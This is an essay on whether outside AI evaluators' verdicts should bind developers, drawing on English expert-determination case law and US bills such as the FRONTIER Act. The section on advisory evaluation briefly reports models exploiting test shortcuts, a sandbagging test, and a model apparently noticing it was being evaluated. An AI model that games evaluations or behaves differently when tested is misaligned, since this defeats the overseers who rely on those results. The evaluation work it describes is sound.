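# Should third-party AI evaluators have binding authority, and how should their errors be reviewed?

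## What expert determination is, and what AI evaluators may decide today

Third-party AI evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test its models or assess its safety measures. They might measure how well a model can break into computer networks, or check whether the company followed its own safety rules. They give their report to the developer (the company that trains and releases the model), and sometimes to a government or the public. The report is rarely binding, so a developer that disagrees with a finding that its model is dangerous can usually release it anyway.

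In expert determination, a procedure in commercial law, the parties to a contract agree to be bound by an independent expert's answer to a stated question. For example, two companies that have agreed on a sale of shares but not on the price can agree to let an accountant set it. The accountant's figure then becomes the price, even if one of them thinks it badly wrong. Courts in England and other common law countries have spent decades deciding when such a figure should stand. Their rules are a useful guide to whether AI evaluators should have the same kind of power and how their mistakes should be handled.

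### How expert determination works

Expert determination grew out of valuation, where two parties who were not in dispute needed a number and someone who knew the trade supplied it. It is now used much more widely. The commercial-law scholar Saidov (2019), in *Challenging a Third-Party Expert Determination*, lists its use to set the new rent under a long lease, value shares, assess the quality of goods, and decide whether a discovery of oil or gas is commercial. Oil companies that have agreed to develop a shared reservoir also use experts to redetermine each company's share.

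Some of these experts settle existing disputes. Others prevent disputes by supplying something the contract needs in order to proceed, such as a revised price in a long-term supply agreement. Testing an AI model before release would mostly be the second kind of work, because the contract would make release depend on a test result, which someone would have to produce whether or not the parties disagreed.

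No statute backs expert determination, so the expert has only the powers that the parties grant by contract. *Expert Determination* (2024), by the law firm Ashurst, gives the example that the expert cannot summon an outsider as a witness, even one who holds crucial information. The general law doesn't supply rules of procedure either, so the parties write their own or leave the expert to choose. Under a typical clause, the parties have 28 days for written submissions and another 14 to comment on each other's, and the expert decides within 90 days. Hearings are unusual. The expert can normally investigate as well as weigh what the parties submit.

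Ashurst's specimen clause shows how much drafters must settle in advance. It identifies the matter for decision and requires a written decision by a deadline. The parties choose the expert together, and if they cannot agree within seven days, either may ask a named professional body to appoint one. Ashurst advises against naming an individual in the contract, since that person may be unavailable or unsuitable years later. The clause makes the decision final and binding "in the absence of manifest error or fraud".

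A decision can be binding without being final. It is binding if it takes legal effect without the parties' further consent. It is final if, in addition, nobody can reopen its merits and it can be challenged only on a few limited grounds. Parties who don't want a final decision can agree that a dissatisfied party may give notice and take the whole question to a court or an arbitrator. If they must comply with the expert's decision in the meantime, it is provisionally binding.

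The contractual basis of expert determination is clearest in how determinations are enforced. The winner of a lawsuit or an arbitration can enforce the judgment or award as of right. An expert determination is closer to a new term of the contract, so if the other side ignores it, the winner has to sue for breach. The court can then award money. Saidov adds that if the expert decided that a party should do something or refrain from it, the court can also order that party to comply, through specific performance or an injunction. For an AI model, such an order matters far more than damages, because damages paid after a release do not undo the release.

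If one party to the agreement skips the expert and goes straight to court, the other can ask the judge to halt the case. English courts have also awarded the wasted legal costs as damages.

### How it differs from similar procedures

Expert determination is most easily confused with arbitration. An arbitrator also gives a binding decision, but acts under a statute and court supervision, and the losing party has more grounds of appeal. Ashurst therefore recommends that the contract state expressly that the expert acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Unlike an arbitrator, the expert can be a company, which suits AI evaluation because organisations do most of that work.

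In an expert determination, a specialist's opinion takes effect without a judge having to accept it. This differs from expert evidence, which a specialist gives to a judge who may reject it.

In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's conduct against a standard and reports the gaps. The report may embarrass the organisation or prompt a regulator to investigate, but the organisation has not agreed to be bound by the auditor's conclusions.

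A certification body attests that a product or process meets a published standard. The certificate's weight depends on the law or the customers. Certification doesn't require parties to agree beforehand that the certifier's answer will settle a question between them.

If a developer and its customer agreed that an auditor's finding would settle whether a delivery went ahead, the auditor would be doing expert determination for that purpose, regardless of their job title.

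### The usual grounds of challenge

A party who dislikes the result normally has to show one of the following:

- **Fraud or collusion:** the expert was dishonest, or conspired with one side.
- **Bias:** the expert was not impartial.
- **Material departure from instructions:** the expert did a different task from the one in the contract, such as valuing the wrong property.
- **Excess of remit:** the expert answered a question that the parties had not referred.
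- **Manifest error, if the contract allows this ground:** the expert made an obvious mistake that affected the result.

An ordinary mistake is not a ground for challenging an expert's determination, at least in England. This finality is the procedure's main attraction and also its main danger, since a party can be bound by a wrong answer.

Saidov disputes the courts' frequent claim that the grounds for challenging an expert's determination are very limited. A party can also argue that the clause is too uncertain to enforce, that the procedure is really arbitration, or that it takes away questions that belong to the courts. Several of these arguments leave the judge considerable discretion. If Saidov is right, a developer that agrees to a final verdict gets less certainty than it probably expects, and so does everyone relying on the developer to comply.

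### What AI evaluators do

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups several related practices under third-party assessment, including evaluation, audit and verification. Separating them by what the evaluator examines helps clarify the question of binding power.

A capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a practice network, and counts how many it completes. Better tools, more attempts or a bigger computing budget can raise the same model's score, so a percentage means little without the test conditions.

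A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections work. The testers may try to trick the model into helping with a weapon it should refuse to discuss, or to evade the systems that monitor for misuse. A model can score high on capability and still do well on a safeguard test if the protections work.

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe how they will measure catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. In a framework audit, an auditor reads the developer's internal records, talks to staff and reports whether the developer followed its framework.

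AI evaluation may not be mature enough to bind people. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The trade association NetChoice (2026) went further in testimony against an Illinois audit bill, arguing that frontier model safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice had reason to put the point strongly because it was opposing a new duty on technology companies, but the Center has no such stake and raises a similar concern. Expert determination avoids part of the problem because the parties can write their own method into the contract without waiting for an industry standard, though that method may not measure danger.

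Evaluators are in demand. In 2026, after AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The article describes evaluators as working under contracts with the companies whose products they test. A developer could therefore set up expert determination by adding a clause to such a contract that makes the evaluator's decision on a particular question final.

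### What a finding does in law

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks for severe risks, but the law firm Akerman found that neither state has a clear mechanism for checking whether developers follow their frameworks. Illinois added an audit duty in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, with the audit duty as the prominent exception. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees a move from asking companies to document their risk management towards asking them to show that it works as intended.

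*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes clear that auditors in Illinois still judge a developer against the developer's own standard. An auditor can find that a company broke its promises, but it is much harder to see how one could fail a company for promising too little.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills and the international approaches are converging on the same core, a safety framework that the developer implements and publishes.

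| Law or proposal | Evaluator's task | Effect of an adverse finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Test models that could pose large-scale risks, alongside the developer's own tests | Nothing automatic; the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, under the Commission's supervision |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No compulsory audit | None laid down; Akerman found no clear way of verifying compliance |
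| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No compulsory audit | None laid down, with the same gap in verification |
| Illinois SB 315 (annual audits from 2028) | Audit whether the developer follows its own framework | Disclosure, which in Akerman's reading leaves the public and others to judge |
| Massachusetts provision, from the Massachusetts Senate (in conference) | Annual compliance audit, plus an evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days | A published report; no power to stop a release |
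| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives (not law) | Assess whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate, and recommend corrections | The developer must answer in writing; only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model |

Of the state measures in the table, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would let evaluators say the most publicly. An evaluator would assess the model's capabilities and safeguards, then review the developer's risk report and record any disagreement with its claims. The evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it, with limited redactions. The developer could therefore not withhold a bad report, though it could still release the model.

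That provision may never become law. It is part of a $575.4 million economic development package that senators passed just after midnight on 24 July (*Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026). The House had already passed its own version, which has no rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the package since 30 July and were still talking on 3 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Bills that lawmakers have not finished by 5 January 2027 expire. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported in November that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, does not expect all of the outstanding bills to be finished in time. The AI rules could fail because the package expires or because negotiators leave them out of the final version.

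The FRONTIER Act is the main federal proposal in the table. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). AI bills have generally moved slowly in the House. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

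The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a class of licensed evaluators called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing duties such as retaining the IVO, giving it access, and responding to and publishing its report. The bill does not list disagreeing with the IVO's recommendations as a violation. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to suspend or restrict a model through an emergency order.

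If Congress passed the bill, much of the rest of the table would change. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a clause that would override state rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples.

California has begun to regulate AI evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations at state level. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. These rules may make it easier to find an evaluator worth trusting with a binding decision, but registration alone does not give an auditor the power to make one.

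None of the measures in the table makes an evaluator's finding binding in the way that an accountant's valuation binds the buyer and seller of shares. A developer that wants its evaluator's findings to be binding in this way has to agree to it.

### A test with 50 tasks

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model. Under its contract with an evaluator, the developer may release the model if it completes fewer than 20% of 50 listed cyber-attack tasks. The contract also specifies the agent program the evaluator must use (the software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again) and the budget for the runs. The evaluator reports that the model completed 9 of the 50 tasks, or 18%, so the developer may release it.

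The model passed by the smallest possible margin. The contract requires fewer than 20 per cent of the 50 attacks to succeed, so the highest passing score is 9. If the evaluator wrongly marked one successful attack as a failure, the true score was 10 and the developer should have held the model back.

In the language of expert determination, the evaluator's remit is the question it has power to decide, which here is whether the model completed fewer than 20% of these tasks under these conditions. Its remit does not include the much larger question of whether the model is safe. The task list, the agent program and the budget are the instructions, which govern how the evaluator must reach its answer. The verdict is the conclusion that the model scored 18% and met the condition. The run logs are data. If the evaluator adds that the model came close on several other tasks, that is a comment, which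 the developer may ignore.

A binding verdict constrains both the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator cannot block the release at 9 just because it has come to distrust the model, and the developer cannot go ahead at 10 just because it thinks one of the tasks was too easy.

In a share sale, the buyer and the seller both have money at stake, and either will sue if the other ignores the expert. The only parties to this contract are the developer and the evaluator. If the model scores 12 and the developer releases it anyway, the evaluator would have to enforce the contract by seeking an injunction, quickly and at its own expense, against the company that pays it. A regulator or a large customer with its own contractual right to hold the developer to the verdict would have a stronger reason to go to court.

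## The case for advice only

Most outside evaluators already work as advisers. Suppose a model completes 12 of the 50 cyber-attack tasks in the contract. If the evaluator only advises, the developer can hold the model back, release it with added safeguards, or decide the tasks were too easy to matter.

AI developers defend this arrangement, and they have an obvious interest in keeping control of their releases. Their arguments still deserve an answer, and some persuade people who don't work for developers.

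### Young and changing tests

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. This gives the evaluator a supporting role, though OpenAI doesn't argue against binding verdicts there. It distinguishes an evaluation, a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgment that may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of the developer's processes. It wants future standards to require enough detail for "decision makers" to understand which claims a test supports.

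One of OpenAI's examples shows the danger of making a raw score binding without review. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a contract had set the limit at 10 hours, the model would have failed on the first estimate and passed on the second.

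An adviser can also pass on information that a binding verdict leaves out. A model's score may still be rising when the testers run out of computing budget, and OpenAI says the evaluator should then report the score as a lower bound. Under the 50-task contract, a model that completes 9 tasks on the agreed budget passes. If the evaluator warns that the model would probably complete more on a bigger budget, the warning does not change the result. Readers of an advisory report can give the same warning the weight it deserves, so advice can sometimes lead to more caution than a verdict would.

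Without agreed methods, evaluators' results are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reported in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that evaluators often designed their studies differently and that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Nearly ten months later, OpenAI still referred to "emerging standards".

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries more about how quickly tests go out of date. He admires the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, because he expects today's criteria to become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". He still wants outside experts to take charge of technical decisions, while the Department of Commerce licenses them and steps in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

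The field's youth is a good reason not to fix one test in an Act that Congress might take years to amend. It is a weaker reason not to let an evaluator's answer bind for one release under a contract, because the parties can rewrite the contract's task list for every new model.

### Weighing benefits against risks

Even a perfect test wouldn't settle whether to release a model. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, a developer that has added safeguards must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the answer depends partly on how it plans to release the model. A model that finds security flaws helps people who repair software as well as people who attack it. A developer might reasonably offer it to a hundred vetted security firms but not to the public, though the test score is the same in both cases.

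The FRONTIER Act makes this weighing part of the evaluator's task. An IVO would assess whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House text defines as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

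Suppose an IVO puts the chance of a $20 billion incident at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $20 million, and a commercially successful model could easily bring benefits worth more than that, so it would pass a simple comparison of expected benefits and losses. Someone who thinks rare disasters deserve extra weight might fail it on the same figures. The bill requires the IVO to consider the probability and size of both benefits and risks, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight to give a disaster. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results.

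If the IVO's conclusion were final, a private firm would decide how much danger the public must accept. That is a serious objection to binding authority over a question this broad. But the developer is also a private firm, so the objection supports letting the government decide more than it supports leaving the decision to the developer.

### Responsibility and frankness

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes and corporate governance. It points out that internal teams know their own systems deeply. The developer can also act on what it learns by delaying a release, restricting access, retraining the model or withdrawing it after launch, whereas the evaluator can only report. If the evaluator's verdict decided whether a model was released, managers with private doubts could release it and later use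 the pass to defend their decision.

King proposes a similar separation within government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops tests for advanced AI, has no power to regulate. King wants it to supply respected methods while other officials remain responsible for licensing and enforcement.

Expert determination is a partial counterexample, because a buyer and seller bound by an accountant's price remain responsible for everything else about the sale. But they also bear the cost of the accountant's mistakes. When an evaluator wrongly passes a dangerous AI model, much of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the procedure, which is a reason to leave the decision with someone accountable to them.

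Evaluators may also speak more frankly when their findings can't block a release. An evaluator that could hold up a launch can expect the developer's lawyers to examine every sentence. It may then write only what it can prove and leave out its suspicions, which are sometimes the most useful part. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but a pass-or-fail verdict would have left out a reason to trust that result less. According to OpenAI, Apollo also found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

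The Frontier Model Forum finds that reviews of a developer's safety reasoning work best when the two sides have enough time and exchange feedback repeatedly. Such exchanges are probably easier when nobody is preparing for a lawsuit. Still, it is a guess that advice-only evaluation makes people franker. Evaluators might take more care over findings that have consequences, and might see little point in annoying a client with findings that have none.

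The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a separate reason to be frank. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that stayed quiet about a weakness would therefore risk its business. The same rule might encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, which would make the important ones easier to overlook.

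### The reporting cycle in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the bill sets out the most developed scheme in which a developer must listen to an evaluator but need not follow its advice. The IVO has access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are, but must report at least every six months. Its work covers both the models the developer releases and those the developer uses only internally.

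Each report identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections. It also describes any limits on the IVO's access, and the lead assessor certifies that it omits nothing material. The IVO sends it at the same time to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, so the government doesn't depend on the developer to pass on bad news. These deadlines then run from the day the developer receives the report:

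| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 14 | Developer | Tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the corrections |
| 7 days after receiving that reply | IVO | Give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| Day 30 | Developer | Send the Under Secretary the key findings and the IVO's opinion; publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report |

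The bill also sets a faster schedule for new evidence. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The developer must write to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer has made the corrections.

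### If the developer rejects a recommendation

Suppose an IVO recommends that a developer switch off its model's ability to run commands on outside computers until it has better monitoring for misuse. The developer thinks its existing monitoring is good enough, but by day 14 it must still describe the actions it has taken or intends to take "to implement the corrective actions". The bill contains no separate procedure for refusing. Replying that it will do nothing would probably comply, although a government lawyer could argue that a refusal is not a description of actions.

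The IVO then gives its opinion, presumably that the response is inadequate, and the developer must send that opinion to the government by day 30. Throughout this process, the model can stay on the market with the feature switched on.

Section 5 sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for procedural failures. They apply to a developer that fails to hire the IVO, give it access, answer it or publish the IVO's report. They also apply to a developer that fails to report to the Under Secretary, fails to obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary has ordered, or makes a material misrepresentation in the developer's report to the government. The Attorney General can sue for the penalty and for an injunction. A developer that replies ten days late could owe $10 million, but these provisions set no penalty for rejecting every recommendation in a timely reply.

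A refusal could still violate another part of the bill. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks or face penalties of the same size. If a developer promises in its framework to carry out its IVO's recommendations, refusing one breaks the law. The developer can avoid this by promising less. It can also change the framework later and publish a justification within 30 days, as long as the framework still meets the government's minimum requirements.

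The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase may allow the government to require developers to make some corrections, in which case some of the IVO's advice could become compulsory. But it may equally concern only IVOs, since it appears among the rules for licensing and overseeing them, and the penalties for developers in section 5 do not mention it.

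### Companies that gain from release

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit advocacy group, objects that the bill would let AI companies decide whether to deploy a high-risk model after doing their own cost-benefit analysis. Its president, Brad Carson, argues in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that these companies have a "strong incentive to release risky AI systems".

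In the $20 billion incident, the developer collects the revenue from the model, while the hospitals or power companies that the attack shuts down bear much of the loss. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will release some models that do more harm than good. The IVO would weigh the harm to everyone but could not act on its conclusion.

Defenders of the bill can reply that publication, penalties and government powers put pressure on the developer. A public report of a serious weakness could alarm customers, and anyone the model later harmed could use the report in court. King adds that the evaluators would face pressure too, because they would compete on reputation and could lose their licences for biased or shoddy work.

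Publication would give the public only part of the record. Under the bill, the developer must publish the IVO's original report, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security, but need not publish its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. The public could therefore learn that an IVO had recommended a correction without learning that the developer had refused it, at least until the next report. ARI also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

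The penalties don't apply to a refusal, and they are modest for companies of this size. A developer with $5 billion of revenue over three years, the minimum for the IVO rules to cover it, takes in about $4.6 million a day. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is less than a quarter of that amount.

Most of the pressure would then have to come from the government. Carson credits the bill with a mechanism to halt deployment, but the Secretary of Commerce could use it only against an imminent catastrophic risk. If an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate but does not find that a catastrophe is imminent, the developer can keep the model on the market and continue to disagree. King counts this restraint in the bill's favour, but it is hard to defend if there is little warning before someone exploits a serious weakness.

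Support for the bill's audit rules extends beyond think tanks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the bill in September, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate. The endorsement is less striking because the auditors could not stop a release. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but also wanted improvements.

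The bill's sponsors may already be moving away from advice alone. Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that they have released a revised outline with "corrective orders when serious risks go unaddressed". The evaluator would still advise, but the government could apparently order a correction before a catastrophe was imminent. The July text is unlikely to pass unchanged. According to Faisal, the chair of the House Energy Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance, and Democrats are set to take control of both chambers in January.

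## The case for a final verdict

Suppose again that the model completes 12 of the 50 cyber-attack tasks, but this time the contract makes the evaluator's verdict final. The developer must hold the model back, and its engineers then find that the evaluator counted three failures as successes, so the true score was 9. Unless the parties agree to a new test, the developer must still hold the model back, because an ordinary mistake is not one of the narrow grounds for overturning a final verdict.

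Anyone who defends finality has to defend that result. The best defence, which did not always persuade English judges, is that a losing party who can reopen wrong verdicts can also try to reopen correct ones, and a court often can't tell them apart without redoing the evaluator's work.

### How English courts came to uphold mistaken valuations

In 1954, an English court might have ruled for the developer. In *Dean v Prince*, decided that year, the Court of Appeal upheld an auditor's valuation of shares in a private company, but accepted that a valuation made under a mistake would not bind the parties. Lord Justice Denning added that judges could intervene without finding the actual error if the figure was "so extravagantly large or so inadequately small" that the valuer must have gone wrong somewhere.

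Denning had changed his mind by the time of *Campbell v Edwards*, reported in Estates Gazette (1976). A tenant wanted to leave her flat, and her lease required her to offer it back to the landlord first, at a price fixed by a surveyor. Landlord and tenant together chose a well-known firm, Chestertons, which set the price at £10,000. After the tenant had moved out and the landlord had taken the flat, he got two more valuations, of £3,500 and £1,250, and sued to avoid being bound by the first.

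The landlord lost without a trial. Lord Denning said, "It is simply the law of contract." People who agree on a valuer have agreed to be bound by an honest figure, even if it is mistaken. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane added that a later valuation at a third of the price was no reason to think Chestertons had gone wrong. Two weeks earlier, the House of Lords had decided that parties could sue a careless valuer, so parties bound by a careless valuation now had a remedy.

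Denning also had practical reasons. The landlord already had the flat, and if the court rejected Chestertons' figure, there was nobody else whom both sides trusted to supply another. These reasons are weaker for AI evaluations, because an evaluator can usually run the same tasks on the same model again soon afterwards.

The new rule was closer to a much older one. In 1754, a judge held that parties were bound by the figure of the man they chose unless they could plainly show gross fraud and partiality. *Nikko Hotels (UK) Ltd v MEPC plc* quotes that case and reaches a stricter result than Campbell's. A London hotel's rent depended on the average price at which it made rooms available to the public. The tenant calculated a rent of £422,359 a year from the prices guests actually paid, while the landlord calculated £597,315 from the published prices. An accountant, advised by a senior barrister,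 agreed with the landlord.

The tenant argued that the accountant had misread the lease, and the difference came to more than £1 million over the six years until the next review. Mr Justice Knox assumed for the sake of argument that the tenant was right, but still upheld the decision. The accountant had answered the question the parties gave him, so his answer bound them even if it was wrong. Knox also rejected the idea that courts should lean towards keeping legal questions for themselves. He thought any leaning should be towards "keeping parties to their agreement", since businesses may have good reasons to prefer an expert to a judge.

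Not every judge agrees with Knox. Saidov reports that Lord Neuberger suggested in 2011 that courts should be able to review an expert's rulings on points of law, and that the Court of Appeal later doubted this because such review could defeat the purpose of using an expert. Saidov wants courts to interfere less than they do now. He describes a case in which a court threw out an architect's decision about how much extra time a builder should have, partly because the architect had made an "impressionistic" assessment instead of calculating the delay. An AI evaluator's judgment about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would often be open to the same complaint.

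Saidov accepts occasional wrong decisions in exchange for a quick and cheap procedure, and says commercial parties know about this trade-off when they sign. Parties who want a court to check the expert's reading of the law can write that into the contract. If they haven't, he thinks courts should presume that they accepted the risk of error.

Making a verdict final can do serious harm if relevant facts emerge later. In *Morgan Sindall Plc v Sawston Farms (Cambs) Ltd* (1998), a buyer had an option to purchase land at a price set by a valuer, who fixed it at £130,000 in October 1996. Estates Gazette recounts that a month later the buyer's solicitors learned of a legal grant made in 1975, which neither side's surveyors had mentioned to the valuer. The trial judge held the buyer to the valuation, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. An AI evaluator could be in the valuer's position if,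 a month after it passed a model, somebody discovered a way around the safeguards it had tested.

### What finality would add to a model release

The usual arguments for expert determination are that it is quick, cheap and confidential, that an expert decides, and that a final answer stops the parties from arguing about the result. Some of these advantages are more useful than others to someone deciding whether to release an AI model.

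Speed matters because AI developers release new models every few months. A court that took two years to review a failed test would usually be ruling on an obsolete model. The Morgan Sindall litigation ended more than two years after the valuation, even though the challenger lost at both stages. Finality doesn't prevent such a lawsuit, but it makes one less attractive and lets a judge dismiss it without hearing evidence about every task, as happened to the landlord's challenge in Campbell.

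Cost matters much less, because the developers that would have to hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act can all afford lawyers. An evaluator with a small staff may not, so a cheap procedure protects the evaluator more than the developer.

Expertise is a stronger argument, but only for some questions. Deciding whether a model really broke into a practice network takes someone who can read the logs and recognize a break-in. A judge would have to choose between other specialists, probably one hired by each side. That is a poor substitute for a specialist both sides chose before they knew the result. But specialists also correct themselves, as METR did with its estimate for GPT-5.4, so the evaluator should finish checking its work before it signs a final verdict.

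Confidentiality can be useful because a public trial about a cyber-attack test could reveal how the attack worked, along with the developer's trade secrets. But customers and the public have good reason to want to know if a model failed. A contract can make the verdict final and still require the evaluator to publish it.

The most valuable benefit is probably that nobody can bargain after seeing the result. The landlord in Campbell looked for second opinions only after he had seen a price he disliked. A developer could likewise seek more evaluations after a bad result, and one of them might pass the model by luck. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of completing each of the 50 tasks in any one run, independently of the others. It will complete 11 on average, but about 31% of the time it will complete 9 or fewer and so pass. If the developer can commission three separate evaluations and rely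 on the best, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 68%.

If the first evaluator's verdict is final, the chance that a model that should fail will pass drops back to 31%. That is still high, and a lucky pass would be just as final as a correct one. The parties can reduce this risk by including more tasks or repeated runs in the evaluator's instructions. They need to do so before the test, because asking for more runs afterwards is the bargaining that finality is supposed to prevent.

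### Proposals to block models that fail

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, contains the clearest proposal to make release depend on an outside verdict. Sexton wants the most powerful models to undergo a compulsory review before release and to stay off the market if they fail. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models that developers submit voluntarily, or a licensed IVO. He complains that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Under the Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would instead have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce.

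Sexton asks for decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible, and for evaluation to continue after launch. In his view, calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the independent verification model, doesn't ask for evaluators' verdicts to be final either. It supports the FRONTIER Act's plan for competing, licensed verifiers, and it wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

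One of Sexton's examples nevertheless helps the case for finality. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's protections, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that developers and customers can't rely on clearance that depends on a company's relationship with the White House. If Congress had made an evaluator's pass final, officials could not have withdrawn it after one report from another company.

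But the jailbreak was also new evidence. If it had been as serious as officials apparently feared, a rule that stopped them from acting would have been dangerous. A sensible final verdict would therefore have to be narrow, settling how the model performed on the agreed test but leaving the government free to respond to something the test had not covered.

### Consent by contract and by framework

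Denning's argument in Campbell rests on agreement. The landlord had helped choose the surveyors, Chestertons, and his solicitors had signed the letter of instruction on his behalf. He had also accepted the risk of a wrong valuation before he knew whom an error would favour. Chestertons might just as easily have valued the lease too low, which would have benefited him.

An AI developer can consent in the same way, by agreeing with an evaluator or a large customer not to release a model that fails a specified test. A developer confident in its model gives up little by signing, and a customer may trust a promise more if the developer can't reargue it after a bad result. The developer can't change the contract without the other side's agreement.

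The developer could instead put the promise in its published safety framework, which the FRONTIER Act would make enforceable. This looks stronger than a contract, because a government lawyer could enforce it even if no customer wanted to sue. But the developer can amend its framework, so it may be able to withdraw its consent when a test looks likely to go badly. The framework would be more binding if it barred changes to the release rule once testing had begun.

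Consent also justifies finality better for a mistaken fail than for a mistaken pass. A developer that agrees to accept a mistaken fail risks its own revenue, but a mistaken pass may injure outsiders. Saidov points out that businesses can protect themselves with a better clause, but that doesn't help someone who never saw the contract.

A developer that submits to an evaluator because a statute requires it has not consented. If Congress required every large developer to sign a contract accepting an IVO's verdict as final, a court would probably treat the verdict as government power exercised by a private body, which American constitutional law limits.

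### Private evaluators and public power in the United States

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the authority that the federal government could give third-party evaluators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes it as a rule against giving a private body unsupervised governmental authority. Private bodies can help an agency as long as they work under its authority and surveillance.

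Two Supreme Court cases about coal set limits on private parties' power to bind others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate hours and wages binding on smaller producers. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

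In *Carter Coal*, the Court objected partly because companies were regulating their own competitors, which it held to be a denial of due process. An IVO with no stake in any AI developer would be less exposed to that objection, but it would still need a government agency above it.

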